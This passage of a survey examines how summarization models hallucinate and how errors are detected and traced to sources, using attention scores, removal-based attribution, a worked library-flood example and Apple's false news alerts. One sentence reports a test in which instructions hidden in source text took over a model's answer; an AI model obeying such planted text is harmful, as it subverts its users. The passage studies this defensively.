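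Onyshchuk and colleagues explain the gap between translation and summarization by separating two failures. A decoder can stop drawing on the source, as in the sentence about friendly staff, or it can attend to the right words and misuse them. "Firefighters have ruined about 300 books" would be an example of misuse. The decoder could attend to "Firefighters", "ruined" and "books" at the right steps, and a score that measures only how concentrated the attention weights are could not distinguish this summary from a true one.

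The distinction is sound, but their experiment doesn't establish that misuse caused the detector's poor performance, because they did not check which words the attention favoured in unfaithful summaries. They note that 57.4% is below even the 0.629 for strongly detached translations, but 57.4% is a balanced accuracy and 0.629 is an area under a curve, so the two aren't directly comparable. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, an area of 0.629 would correspond to a balanced accuracy of about 59%. By that estimate, the detector did about as well on summaries as on partly detached translations.

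Uniform attention is a reasonable standard for a translation, which should cover its whole source, but not for a summary, which should leave most of its source out. If a summarizer faithfully copies one sentence that makes up 5% of the article and attends only to that sentence, its distance from uniform is 0.95, which would be a warning sign in a translation. A variant of ALTI+ in *HalOmi* (2023), a multilingual benchmark, would have the same problem. It detects omissions in translations by checking how much each source token contributed, but most of an article contributes nothing to a good summary.

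### Words that the summarizer copied and got wrong

*Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products* (Marfurt and Henderson, 2022) provides a better test because it uses the attention of the model that wrote the summaries, a large BART fine-tuned on CNN/DailyMail. The method tries to match each summary token to a position in the article. A token matches if it also appears at one of the four source positions with the largest cross-attention weights, averaged over two of the upper layers. The method then takes a vote among neighbouring tokens to choose the position, assuming that BART copies whole phrases in order. It treats a summary sentence as suspicious if it has few matches, and an unmatched phrase as suspicious if it begins with a high-entropy choice.

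They tested this on 250 summaries from the existing FRANK dataset, where 0.4% of the words were hallucinations, and on 150 sentences of their own, selected as likely to contain errors. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the share of flagged words that are hallucinations, averaged over all thresholds. Random guessing would get a score roughly equal to the share of hallucinated words in the data.

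| | Extrinsic: detector | Extrinsic: guessing | Intrinsic: detector | Intrinsic: guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRANK | 0.349 | 0.002 | 0.012 | 0.002 |
| Selected sentences | 0.344 | 0.12 | 0.052 | 0.03 |

The detector found a useful share of the extrinsic hallucinations and almost none of the intrinsic ones. The first result was not due to attention alone. On the selected sentences, entropy alone scored 0.320 for all hallucinations and attention matching alone scored 0.326. A baseline that checked only for summary words missing from the article, without using the model, scored 0.282.

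For intrinsic errors, the matching is more informative than the score. Of the 82 intrinsic hallucinated words in the two datasets, about 55 were in phrases the method had matched to the article. In one error, BART wrote that Mike Tyson "lived in a gaudy, abandoned mansion in Ohio". BART copied "gaudy" and "abandoned" from the article, and its attention pointed to them there, but they describe the mansion as it is now, not as it was when Tyson lived there.

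This is the best available evidence for misuse, though it partly follows from the definitions. Marfurt and Henderson count an error as intrinsic when it combines information from the article wrongly, so most of its words were bound to appear there. The question remains open for extrinsic errors. Only about 11% of the words in those errors had a match, but a word that is absent from the article can't match anything. BART could write "blaze" while attending closely to "Firefighters", and this method would find no match.

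They also tried to detect wrongly combined passages directly, reasoning that a summary sentence is probably wrong if it joins two passages that the encoder's self-attention barely connects. The Tyson sentence fitted this idea, but across both datasets a score based on it did barely better than marking every word as a hallucination.

### Detectors for newer models

Recent detectors mostly work with decoder-only models, where they can compare the attention on the document with the attention on the text written so far. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, compute a ratio for every head:

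$$LR = \frac{\bar{A}_{\text{document}}}{\bar{A}_{\text{document}} + \bar{A}_{\text{new}}}$$

Each $\bar{A}$ is the average weight per token. If a head gives 80% of its weight to an 800-token document and 20% to the 20 tokens written so far, the averages are 0.001 and 0.01 and the ratio is about 0.09. The size of the ratio means little by itself, so a simple classifier learns from labelled examples which heads' ratios are associated with hallucinations. Cross-attention has no equivalent ratio, because its weights cover only the document.

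Chuang's group trained the classifier on a chatbot's answers to questions and tested it on the same chatbot's summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The area under the ROC curve was 0.853 when they gave it the exact passages to classify, but 0.661 when it had to classify every run of eight tokens. The second test is closer to real use, since nobody knows in advance where an error begins and ends.

Even so, the signal was strong enough to be useful. In another experiment, they trained a second classifier on CNN/DailyMail summaries instead of answers to questions. They had the model draft eight candidates for each run of eight tokens and kept the one this classifier rated most faithful. The number of XSum summaries with hallucinations fell from 510 to 414 out of 1,000. A text-based checker trained on about 700 times as many examples did about as well in the same role.

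Other designs use different parts of the attention pattern. *AggTruth* (2025) uses only the attention weights from new tokens to the supplied passage, while *LEMON* (2026) trains a network on attention maps so that it can monitor models that were not used in training. Results vary between models. In *From Attribution to Abstention*, the area under the curve was 0.73 to 0.77 for a medical model, but most versions of the same score were close to chance for a general model. *AgenticSum* (2026) describes a clinical summarization system that measures the share of attention on the source and checks meaning separately. The paper acknowledges that attention to the source does not determine whether the source supports a statement.

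### Symptoms and causes

When a detector finds that a model's own attention stays fixed on one or two tokens, those tokens are unlikely to explain the output, and the prefix or the training data is a better place to look. A normal attention pattern is less informative, because copied words in a false sentence also produce one.

But the same symptom can have several causes. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues trained a small classifier only on hallucinations that they had provoked with misspellings, capital letters and inserted tokens. It also recognized natural hallucinations in translations of unaltered talks and legal texts, with areas under the curve of 0.965 and 0.914, so the same pattern appeared without those changes to the source. When they computed the same features from attention weights instead of relevance scores, the figures fell to 0.686 and 0.701, so attention was also a poorer indicator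 of the symptom.

Reducing errors with a detector doesn't identify their cause either. Chuang and colleagues used the detector only to choose between drafts and didn't change the model's attention, so their experiment cannot show that too little attention to the document caused the errors. To test that, someone would have to change the attention and see whether the false statement disappeared.

Some detectors never examine the model that made the mistake. *FlashAttention with Statistics* (2026) reports that small language models, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, can detect hallucinations in a larger model's answers using their own attention as they process those answers. Such a detector can judge an answer correctly without providing any information about how the larger model generated it.

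## Finding the relevant source passage after the summary is written

People checking a finished summary usually want to know where in the document to look. Some systems record their sources while generating a summary, but BART and PEGASUS do not, so someone has to work out the links to the document afterwards. Passage-finding methods search the document for text that supports the summary, using only the two texts. Influence methods estimate which parts of the document affected the output, so they also need the model.

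A search for supporting passages and an influence method both highlight source sentences. They often highlight the same ones for a correct summary, but can differ when the summary contains an error. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that misreads a fact. A search for support may return nothing, because no passage supports the false statement, but an influence method should return the passage the model misread.

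### Searching for support

The simplest search compares every source sentence with the summary sentence and returns the most similar ones. ROUGE can do this by counting shared words. BERTScore compares vectors for individual tokens, so "boat" can partly match "ship". SimCSE turns each whole sentence into one vector and measures the angle between the two:

$$\mathrm{sim}(s, y) = \frac{u_s \cdot u_y}{\lVert u_s \rVert\, \lVert u_y \rVert}$$

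where $u_s$ and $u_y$ are the vectors for the source sentence and the summary sentence. The result is 1 when they point in the same direction.

Looking for the source sentence most similar to the summary can lead a reader to the wrong passage. The false summary of the library article was "Firefighters have tackled a blaze at a library in Kent." The article's last sentence shares the most words with it ("library", "in" and "Kent"), while the sentence about what the firefighters did shares only one. A reader who checked the closest match would confirm the location but learn nothing about the blaze.

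Entailment models classify whether one text implies another, contradicts it, or does neither. Such a model could detect that a basement under water is evidence against "blaze", which a similarity score cannot show. To search a document, we pair each source sentence with the summary sentence and keep the highest scores. This fails when the evidence is split across sentences, as in the article where the reader has to work out the runner's age from two sentences and neither implies it alone.

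We can also ask a language model which source sentences are relevant. It can process the whole document at once, resolve pronouns such as "he" and combine information from several sentences, but it generates its answer as new text, which may be wrong.

### What readers marked and what PEGASUS needed

In *Source Identification in Abstractive Summarization*, Suhara and Alikaniotis (2024) built SourceSum, a benchmark of PEGASUS summaries and human reference summaries. Annotators read news articles of up to 15 sentences and marked each sentence that would be valuable in writing the summary. They then judged whether they could write the summary from the marked sentences alone. They judged that they could for 95.0% of the PEGASUS summaries on CNN/DailyMail, but for only 37.3% on XSum.

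Suhara and Alikaniotis removed the summaries that failed this check, which left 1,211 pairs of articles and summaries. SourceSum therefore tests how well a method finds evidence that exists, but not how well it would trace an error.

Two of the methods they compared use PEGASUS itself. One averages the cross-attention weights over all heads, layers and tokens. The other, perplexity gain, is occlusion applied to whole sentences:

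$$R(s) = \mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X_{\setminus s}) - \mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X), \qquad \mathrm{PPL}(Y \mid X) = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid X, y_{<t})\Big)$$

Here $X_{\setminus s}$ is the article without sentence $s$. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model chooses between at each step. If removing a sentence raises perplexity from 2 to 5, the sentence scores 3.

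The table gives mean average precision for the PEGASUS summaries, which is 1 when a method ranks all the marked sentences above the rest.

| Method | XSum | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity gain | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SimCSE | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| BERTScore | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| ROUGE | 0.67 | 0.85 |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| LexRank | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Cross-attention | 0.48 | 0.35 |

On CNN/DailyMail, where only 2.9% of the distinct words in a PEGASUS summary were absent from the source, counting the words that the summary shared with each source sentence was enough to find the relevant ones. On XSum, removing sentences from the source worked better. GPT-3.5 did badly, but it was given the summary with one source sentence at a time, and it is an old model.

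Cross-attention came last, below even LexRank, which ranks sentences by how central they are to the article and does not use the summary. For one summary, about an energy park in Scotland winning a contract to assemble wind turbines, cross-attention ranked the article's last sentence first. Translation models often put spare attention on the final tokens of the source, and PEGASUS may have done the same here, though a single example cannot establish that.

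The annotators' choices are also debatable. For the turbine summary, they marked two sentences about the contract but not the one reporting that Siemens would use the yard "for assembling turbines". More importantly, they marked what a reader would find useful, whereas perplexity gain measures what affected PEGASUS. If the model relied on a sentence that no reader would cite, the evaluation would penalize an influence score that correctly identified it.

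Another experiment suggests that this does happen. Suhara and Alikaniotis gave the summarizers only the marked sentences. On CNN/DailyMail this made little difference or helped slightly, but on XSum the ROUGE-1 score of PEGASUS fell from 53.4 to 48.4, and that of BART from 50.3 to 47.3. The summaries also contained new errors. Given a full article about a local election, PEGASUS correctly wrote that the Conservatives had taken control of Derbyshire County Council, but given only the marked sentences, it attributed a quotation to "Conservative leader Simon Danczuk". The article gives the leader's name as Barry Lewis. Sentences that a reader doesn't need may therefore still help prevent the model from making up details.

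### Removing sentences at random

ContextCite is an influence method that extends occlusion from one sentence at a time to random groups of sentences. For an article with $d$ sentences, let $v$ be a list of $d$ ones and zeros, where $v_i = 1$ means that sentence $i$ stays in. The method draws $n$ such lists at random, keeping each sentence with probability ½. For each list it runs the model once, with the text written so far held fixed, and records the probability $f(v)$ of the statement we want to explain. It then fits a linear model to the results:

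$$\log \frac{f(v)}{1 - f(v)} \approx b + \sum_{i=1}^{d} w_i v_i$$

The weight $w_i$ is the influence score of sentence $i$. The left-hand side, the logit of the probability, suits a linear model better than the probability itself because it can take any value, not only those between 0 and 1. Suppose the method fits $b = -2$ for the library summary, a weight of 3 for the sentence about firefighters, and zero for the others. It then predicts a probability of 0.73 with that sentence and 0.12 without it.

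The fit uses LASSO, which minimizes the squared error plus a penalty, $\lambda \sum_i |w_i|$, that sets most weights to exactly zero. Without the penalty, the method would need at least as many runs as there are sentences, because with fewer runs, infinitely many sets of weights would fit equally well. The penalty is suitable when only a few sentences matter, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found was usually true of statements in CNN/DailyMail summaries. In one example, 32 runs were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

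ContextCite was tested on Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, two decoder-only models, using CNN/DailyMail and two question-answering datasets. One measure was how far a statement's log-probability fell when the $k$ highest-scoring sentences were removed. The other, the linear datamodeling score, is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual effects of random removals. With 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat gradients, text similarity, averaged attention and removing one sentence at a time. More runs, up to 256, could improve it further. Averaged attention came close for Llama but did poorly for Phi, so good results with one model may not carry over to another.

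Both measures define influence as the effect of removing text. ContextCite learns to predict that effect, so the measures favour it over methods with a different aim. Cohen-Wang and colleagues ran a more independent test by hiding instructions in the source text that took over the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the planted text first more than 95% of the time. But an instruction that takes over the whole answer is an unusually strong cause, and a misread detail would be harder to find.

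ContextCite's model is linear, so it has the same limitation as Shapley values. With enough runs and a negligible penalty, each sentence about the runner's age would get a weight of about 2.2, whether the article repeats the age or the reader has to work it out.

The scores also depend on which part of the summary we choose as the statement. If we choose the whole sentence "Firefighters have tackled a blaze at a library in Kent", the article's last sentence may score highly because it supplied the correct word "Kent". Choosing only "blaze" avoids this but misses any influence that came through the words before it. Running the method on the whole sentence, on "blaze" and on "Firefighters" would give a better picture than any one of these alone.

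Influence and support can also be used together to find errors. Cohen-Wang and colleagues gave Llama-3-8B the sentences that had most influenced one of its answers and asked whether the answer followed from them. The model detected its own errors substantially better this way than when it reread the whole text. They tested question answering, not summarization, but the same reasoning applies to summaries. If the passages that most influenced a statement do not support it, the statement is worth checking.

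### Learning which attention heads to use

Even 32 runs for each summary add up. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, describe a cheaper method, AT2, that predicts the effects of removal from attention weights. For each head $h$ in layer $\ell$, let $a_{\ell h}(s)$ be the attention that the statement's tokens pay to source sentence $s$, added up over the sentence and averaged over the statement. The influence score is

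$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

With equal coefficients $\theta_{\ell h}$, this is ordinary averaged attention, but AT2 learns the coefficients. Training makes 32 random removals from each of 2,000 example texts and adjusts the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the scores and the measured effects. This requires about 64,000 runs of the model. Afterwards, scoring a new statement takes less than half the time of a single run. After roughly 2,000 summaries, AT2 has used less computation in total, including training, than a method that needs 32 runs per summary.

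In tests on newer versions of the same two models, with datasets including CNN/DailyMail, AT2 performed about as well as a separate linear model fitted to each text using many removals. It consistently beat averaged attention, including on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging did badly. Coefficients learned from a general collection of instructions worked about as well as those learned from the task itself.

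This partly clarifies the dispute over whether attention can serve as an explanation. Attention weights evidently contain a good deal of information about influence, but only removal experiments can identify the heads whose weights contain it. These heads also differ between models. The large coefficients for Phi-3.5-mini were concentrated in the middle layers, while those for Llama-3.1-8B were spread throughout. Anyone who switches to another model would have to repeat the training.

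Neither ContextCite nor AT2 has a published test on an encoder-decoder summarizer. ContextCite should transfer easily, since it uses only the model's probabilities. AT2 could use cross-attention weights. Context mixing would blur the results, but probably less for whole sentences than for single words.

### Linking false sentences to the source

Most passage-finding systems leave an unsupported sentence without a link. The reader then can't tell whether the system found no relevant passage or found one that disagrees. Ernst, Slobodkin and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did That Come From?*, therefore define a task in which false sentences get links too. The goal is the smallest set of source sentences that tells a reader as much as possible about whether a summary sentence is faithful. Ideally, once we have read the linked set $A$, the rest of the document $D$ has nothing to add about the summary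 sentence $g$:

$$I(g;\, D \setminus A \mid A) = 0$$

where $I$ is conditional mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another when we already know a third.

A faithful summary sentence is linked to the source text that supports it. For an unfaithful sentence, there are four possibilities, which the table illustrates with a summary sentence about a mayor who introduced a climate initiative this week. Two experts sorted the unfaithful sentences in 45 summaries into these four categories.

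| Link | What the source contains | Share of unfaithful sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | The mayor denies having any such plans | 11% |
| Near match | The prime minister announces a climate initiative | 36% |
| Expected place | The only passage about the mayor concerns the budget | 36% |
| None | Nothing about the mayor or the climate | 17% |

The sample is small, but the two experts agreed well (a kappa of 0.69, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). By the usual definition, only the contradictions are intrinsic hallucinations, so nearly nine in ten of these false sentences would count as extrinsic. Yet almost half of them had a closely related passage in the source, so it is worth searching the source even when an error is labeled extrinsic.

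Large language models, including GPT-3.5-Turbo and several smaller models, wrote all the summaries. The sources were interviews and council meetings of about 950 words. The breakdown might differ for encoder-decoder summaries of news articles.

To build the full dataset, ten trained crowd workers linked 300 summaries to their sources. When a sentence was false, they could read an earlier annotator's explanation of the mistake and were told to choose links that fit it. An expert checked part of the dataset and judged 94% of those links correct. But two workers' choices for the same sentence overlapped by only 0.47 on average, measured as the number of words both selected divided by the number either selected. They usually agreed on the central sentence but differed about how much to include around it.

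Ernst and colleagues then asked language models to find the links without giving them any training examples. F1 combines the share of a model's links that are correct with the share of all the correct links that the model finds.

| Model | F1 |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.56 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.54 |
| Entailment model | 0.09 |

Gemini generally found the central sentences but added others that repeated them. Its score may be closer to human level than it looks, since an overlap of 0.47 between two people corresponds to an F1 of about 0.64. The comparison is rough because one figure is based on words and the other on sentences. The entailment model always chose two sentences, which limited its score, but it also found only 11% of the correct links. It judged each source sentence on its own, and a single line of conversation rarely implies or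 contradicts a whole summary sentence.

### Whether the links help

Four research students checked 76 summary sentences against their sources. Each document went to one student with highlights, taken from the human-made links, and to another without. The highlights cut the average time per sentence substantially, from 108 to 76 seconds, while balanced accuracy rose from 77.9% to 82.1%. The accuracy gain amounts to only a few sentences, and it depended on links made by people who had seen an explanation of each error. Nobody checking a new summary has such an explanation.

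In practice, the links would be machine-made. In a smaller test with 14 documents and two students, Gemini's links cut the time from 118 to 86 seconds, but accuracy fell from 77% to 68%. The students found these highlights less focused, often running over several paragraphs. The instructions may also have lowered accuracy by describing the highlights as sufficient in most cases. A student who trusted them would finish quickly but answer wrongly whenever Gemini had missed the important sentence. The drop could be chance with so few documents, but it is a reason to test a highlighting tool for accuracy as well as speed.

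Ernst and colleagues also had automatic checkers judge the summary sentences, using either the full source or only the human-made links. Six of the nine checkers improved with the links. The three that did best with the full source all got worse, including GPT-4o, which fell from 75.7% to 67.6%. Links became more useful when the researchers mixed each source with nine unrelated documents. GPT-4o scored 71.2% with all ten documents and 73.6% with only the sentences that Gemini selected.

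The links also helped some models correct errors. Llama 3.1 8B fully corrected 15% of 20 false sentences when given the full source and 65% when given only the linked sentences. Claude 3.5 Haiku corrected 45% with the full source and 50% when the links were highlighted within it, but only 30% with the linked sentences alone, apparently because it needed the surrounding text.

They also found that source passages linked to unfaithful summary sentences came from all parts of the document, while those linked to faithful ones clustered near the beginning. If the linked passage was in the last tenth of the document, the summary sentence was nearly twice as likely to be unfaithful as faithful. Idioms and other non-literal expressions, such as a remark that Fidel Castro was "on his last legs", appeared in 25% of the passages linked to unfaithful sentences and 9% of those linked to faithful ones.

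Ernst and colleagues present position and figurative language as possible causes of hallucination, and both are plausible. But people linked claims to source passages by reading the texts, so a link shows that a passage is relevant to a claim, not that the model used it. Rewriting an idiom in plain words and running the summarizer again would directly test whether the idiom caused the error.

### Auditing clinical summaries

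The tool in *From Attribution to Abstention* needs no removals or training. It assigns each generated token to the source sentence that receives the most pooled attention. For each summary sentence, it then cites every source sentence that was assigned at least a set share of the summary sentence's tokens.

On summaries of radiology reports and doctor-patient conversations, these links reached F1 scores of 88 to 97 out of 100. Matching by text similarity scored between 32 and 40, and random links scored about 30. The ranking was nearly the reverse in SourceSum, where similarity did well and averaged cross-attention came last. The two studies used different models and documents. People marked the sentences in SourceSum, while in the medical study a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, chose the reference links and the researchers inspected 100 of them by hand. In both studies, the reference links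 record which source text supports the summary. The medical study's researchers describe their method as correlational rather than causal.

Claude also judged whether each summary sentence was faithful. For the medically trained model, 63% of the sentences with correct links were faithful, compared with 42% of those with incorrect links. More than a third of the sentences that pointed to the right passages therefore failed to report them accurately, so a clinician would still need to check each sentence against its linked passages.

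The tool scores how well the source supports each sentence, and the score is low when the sentence's attention is spread thinly. The researchers proposed withholding the lowest-scoring sentences for a clinician to review. Withholding 20% of the medical model's sentences raised the share of faithful sentences in its summaries from 61.7% to 72.6%. Those figures imply that about four in five of the withheld sentences were unfaithful, so reviewing them is a good use of a clinician's time, but more than half of all the unfaithful sentences stayed in. For a general-purpose model, withholding sentences raised the faithful share by only two or three points.

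### Errors passed along a conversation

A model sometimes repeats an earlier mistake. Tang, Barke and Agarwal (2026) study this in *Tokengeist*, using long conversations between users and AI agents that look up information and act on it. In one example, an airline's agent promises that travel insurance will cover a full refund. The promise depends on an eligibility decision the agent had already made by combining the customer's health reason for cancelling with a database record from much earlier in the conversation. Ordinary attention-based attribution points instead to the message just before the promise, which only confirmed the cancellation.

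Tang and colleagues call this failure provenance collapse. Once the model has restated information from the source, later text can draw on the restatement, so a single pass of attribution stops at the restatement instead of reaching the source. Distance alone does not explain the failure, since when the original source was at most four messages back, single-pass attention found it 59% of the time if the dependence was direct, but 21% of the time if it ran through one or two intermediate messages.

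Their method, Tokengeist, repeats the attribution. It scores all earlier messages and keeps up to three. If the model wrote one of these, the method attributes that message too, continuing until it reaches something the user wrote or the system's instructions. If it reaches a database result, it moves to the request that produced it. With averaged attention or AT2 as the scorer, the share of original sources found on the larger of two test sets rose from 18% to 87%, averaged over four models. With ContextCite, it rose from 22–28% to 76–80%, but ContextCite was much slower. On one model, it took an average of 70 seconds per traced statement, compared with just over one second for attention.

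A summary prefix creates a similar problem on a smaller scale, since one pass may trace "blaze" only as far as "Firefighters" in the prefix. But Tokengeist works only with whole messages, and Tang and colleagues leave tracing within a single generated text to future work.

Not every error has a source to find. An agent may distort a value that appears earlier in the conversation, such as an appointment time, or follow an instruction that the user has since corrected. Both kinds of error can be traced to a source, but an invention can't, because nothing earlier in the conversation supports it.

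In one case, a user asked an agent to cancel a flight and a hotel, then corrected the request to the hotel only, but the agent cancelled the flight anyway. The first request is the source of the error, and the correction is the evidence that the agent was wrong. With averaged attention, Tokengeist was much better at finding the sources of errors (F1 of 0.66) than the corrective evidence (0.28). A single pass scored 0.16 for sources and 0.30 for corrective evidence. A tool may therefore find where an error came from without showing the reader why it is an error.

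These scores depend on reference answers that language models produced. Four GPT models mapped each statement to its sources, and a vote usually decided between their answers. Three of the researchers reviewed 100 of the first model's mappings and accepted 95%, and one of them settled 52 difficult cases by hand. Only about 100 of the benchmark's 3,970 statements are hallucinations.

The GPT models also classified some errors as having no source, based on reading the conversation. Such a reading can show that no earlier text supports a statement, but not that no earlier text caused it. These rules would classify BART's claim that Naoki Tsukahara was born in Tokyo as an invention without a source, even though the name in the biography triggered it.

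## Diagnosing an inappropriate summary

A reader with the library article can correct "Firefighters have tackled a blaze at a library in Kent" without knowing what caused the mistake. Fixing the summarizer is harder, because at least four faults could produce this sentence, and each needs a different repair.

| Cause | How it could lead to "blaze" | Repair most likely to help |
|---|---|---|
| Misread passage | The model treats "pumping out the building" as a description of firefighting | A stronger model, or a check of each summary sentence against the article |
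| Learned association | Firefighters tackle blazes in most training summaries, and those summaries are true | More training examples in which firefighters do other work |
| Noisy training summaries | Many training summaries mention fires that their articles do not | Removing or correcting those summaries |
| Unlucky decoding choice | "Blaze" had a probability of 5% and the program happened to pick it | Settings that avoid improbable words |

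The wrong repair usually achieves little. New decoding settings, for example, will not help much if "blaze" has a probability of 80%.

Real summarizers have made errors that fit the second and third rows. In *To Point or Not to Point*, Wilber, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) describe a model trained on XSum that wrote "firefighters are continuing to search for a man" about a rollercoaster crash, although the article described the rescue in the past tense. They suspect that the model had learned a common news phrase. They also prevented a CNN/DailyMail model from copying from its source, and its summary of a football story ended with an instruction to "click here" for more football news. The human reference for that story ended with a similar line, so the training data probably contained many like it.

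### Working through one error with the model

Suppose we have the library summarizer, a fine-tuned BART, and its fine-tuning data. The figures in this example are invented, but all the tests are possible.

We first mark "blaze" as the error, because changing it to "flood" would make the sentence true. We then need to explain why the model produced "blaze" rather than "flood". We also note that the sentence starts with "Firefighters", because the error may depend on that opening.

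The original summary came from beam search, so we next regenerate it by drawing 20 random samples, and 12 of them mention a fire. We also compare the two versions of the sentence directly, and the model assigns the one with "blaze" about three times the probability of the one with "flood". These results rule out an unlucky choice and a search that missed a more probable sentence. If only one sample had mentioned a fire, decoding would have been partly to blame, but we would still not know why the model gave the word any probability at all. Even 20 samples without the error would not prove that it is rare, since an error with a 14% chance of appearing in each sample has about a 5% chance of appearing in none of the 20.

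Next, we remove the article, then show the model single sentences and pairs of sentences. For "blaze", we keep the prefix "Firefighters have tackled a" fixed.

| What the model sees | Probability of "Firefighters" as first word | Probability of "blaze" after the prefix |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| No article | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Only the basement under water | 0.03 | 0.70 |
| Only the flood and the books | 0.02 | 0.66 |
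| Only the firefighters pumping | 0.48 | 0.83 |
| Only Kent and the reopening | 0.01 | 0.84 |
| The basement and the flood together | 0.04 | 0.58 |

With no article, "blaze" is more likely than before, so the model doesn't need any passage to produce the word once it has written the prefix. It may still use a passage when the article is present. Because an empty input is unlike anything in the model's fine-tuning, we repeat the test with an unrelated article about football. The probability of "blaze" is 0.80, which makes it less likely that the empty input caused the result.

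The single-sentence results show that "firefighters" comes from the sentence about pumping, so the article did contribute to the error, but through the prefix. They also show that the two sentences about water lower the probability of "blaze", so the model used the evidence against a fire but gave it too little weight. None of the six pairs raises "blaze" above 0.84, so there is no sign that the model built the false claim by joining two sentences. This doesn't rule out larger combinations, and at 0.84 there is little room for any passage to raise the probability.

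To test whether the model misread the passage or associates firefighters with fires, we edit the passage and generate a new summary. When we replace "Firefighters" with "Engineers", the summary no longer mentions a fire. When we keep the firefighters but say that they pumped flood water out of the basement, the summary still mentions a fire, so the ambiguous phrase "pumping out the building" is not the problem. Because any edit can change the output when the model's options are almost equally likely, we also change "Monday" to "Tuesday" as a control, and the summary stays the same. Finally, we write ten new articles in which firefighters do work that involves no fire, such as freeing a trapped horse or inspecting a school. Seven of the ten summaries mention a fire, so the fault is not limited to the library article.

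Last, we look for the association between firefighters and fires in the training data. Of the 1,000 fine-tuning summaries about firefighters, 700 mention a fire, and in 680 of those cases the matching article does too. The other 20 summaries are noisy, but deleting them would probably change little. If BART also continues the prefix with "blaze" before fine-tuning, the association may come from pretraining. Influence scores can help find relevant examples when there is no obvious phrase to search for.

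The best diagnosis is that the model learned to associate the word "Firefighters" with fires, and that the article's account of a flood did not override this association. Counts in the training data are only circumstantial evidence for this. The direct test is to add accurate summaries about firefighters doing other work, retrain the model with several random starting values, and summarize the ten articles again. If fires still appear in the summaries, the repair has failed, but the diagnosis could still be right if there were too few new examples.

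### Working from the text alone

Someone who has only the article and the summary can still mark "blaze" and find the sentences about the flood, and source links speed up this kind of checking. The reader can then call the error an intrinsic hallucination and correct it, but can't tell which of the four causes in the table produced it, because the article and summary would be the same in each case.

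Most users of a commercial system that accepts text of their choice can also ask for another summary, delete a sentence from the article, or replace "Firefighters" with "Engineers". But few products let a user choose the first words of a summary, and many don't show probabilities, so the user has to count how often the error appears. Reliably detecting a drop in the error rate from 80% to 60% takes about 80 summaries of each version of the article. If the product always returns the same summary for the same text, the user has to vary irrelevant details, such as names and days, instead of repeating the request. The operator might also update the model during the test.

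### Apple's news alerts

In December 2024, some iPhones showed an alert under the name of BBC News that read "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". Mangione, who was accused of murdering the insurance executive Brian Thompson, had not shot himself. Apple's software had written the alert by summarizing several BBC notifications. The BBC found that the alert's other two items, about Syria and South Korea, were accurate. An earlier alert had reduced a *New York Times* story about an arrest warrant for the Israeli prime minister to "Netanyahu arrested", according to a screenshot that the BBC could not verify.

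More errors followed in January. The BBC's *Apple AI alert falsely claimed Luke Littler had already won darts final* traces that claim to a story about Littler winning the semi-final. Another alert said that "Brazilian tennis player, Rafael Nadal" had come out as gay. Nadal is Spanish, and the alert appeared to come from a story about a Brazilian player, João Lucas Reis da Silva.

These links identify the relevant stories but not the causes of the errors. If the notification about the Brazilian player left out his name, the model may have supplied a famous one from its training. If another notification in the same group mentioned Nadal, the model may have merged the two stories. To test either idea, one would need the exact group of notifications, which depends on the alerts that a particular phone has received. The BBC points out that most users' summaries are therefore probably unique,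 which makes them hard to reproduce.

Apple declined to comment in December. In January 2025 it suspended the summaries for news and entertainment apps. In its statement in the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*, Apple promised improvements in a future update but did not give a cause for the errors. The summaries returned in a test version of iOS 26, according to heise online's *AI summaries reactivated*.

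Apple had published more about the model than about the errors. It calls the base models ["dense decoder-only"] in its technical report, so the model was not an encoder-decoder.

 

Apple (2024) describes an on-device version with about 3 billion parameters, plus adapters fine-tuned separately for emails, messages and notifications. Larger models generated the training summaries for these adapters, and a filter removed the poor ones. Apple also compressed the model to an average of 3.7 bits per parameter. It tested 750 responses for each use, including summaries of several items at once, and acknowledged that summaries sometimes lost important nuance. Mistakes in the synthetic summaries or damage from the compression could therefore also cause an inappropriate summary, but outsiders could not test either possibility.

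Outsiders could later run controlled inputs, because Apple (2025) opened its newer on-device model, also a decoder, to app developers. The non-profit AI Forensics used developer tools to test it, as AppleInsider reports. In AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* (2026), summaries of 200 generated news stories mentioned the main character's ethnicity 53% of the time for white people, 64% for Black people and over 80% for Hispanic or Asian people. In 900 ambiguous social situations, the model invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of these followed a stereotype. Google's Gemma3-1B, which is about a third of the size, invented an association in 6% of cases.

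Such tests are good evidence about which inputs change the output. They cannot show whether the error comes from pretraining, synthetic summaries or compression, and the comparison with Gemma shows only that a small model can make this error less often. The tests came more than a year after the Mangione alert and probably used a different version of the model, so they do not explain that alert.

### Networks with a copy switch

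Some summarizers record part of the answer as they write. Abigail See, Peter Liu and Christopher Manning introduced the pointer-generator network in 2017, and it can either copy a word from the source or generate one from its vocabulary. At each step it calculates a number between 0 and 1, $p_{gen}$, and uses it to mix two sets of probabilities:

$$P(w) = p_{gen}\,P_{vocab}(w) + (1 - p_{gen})\,P_{copy}(w)$$

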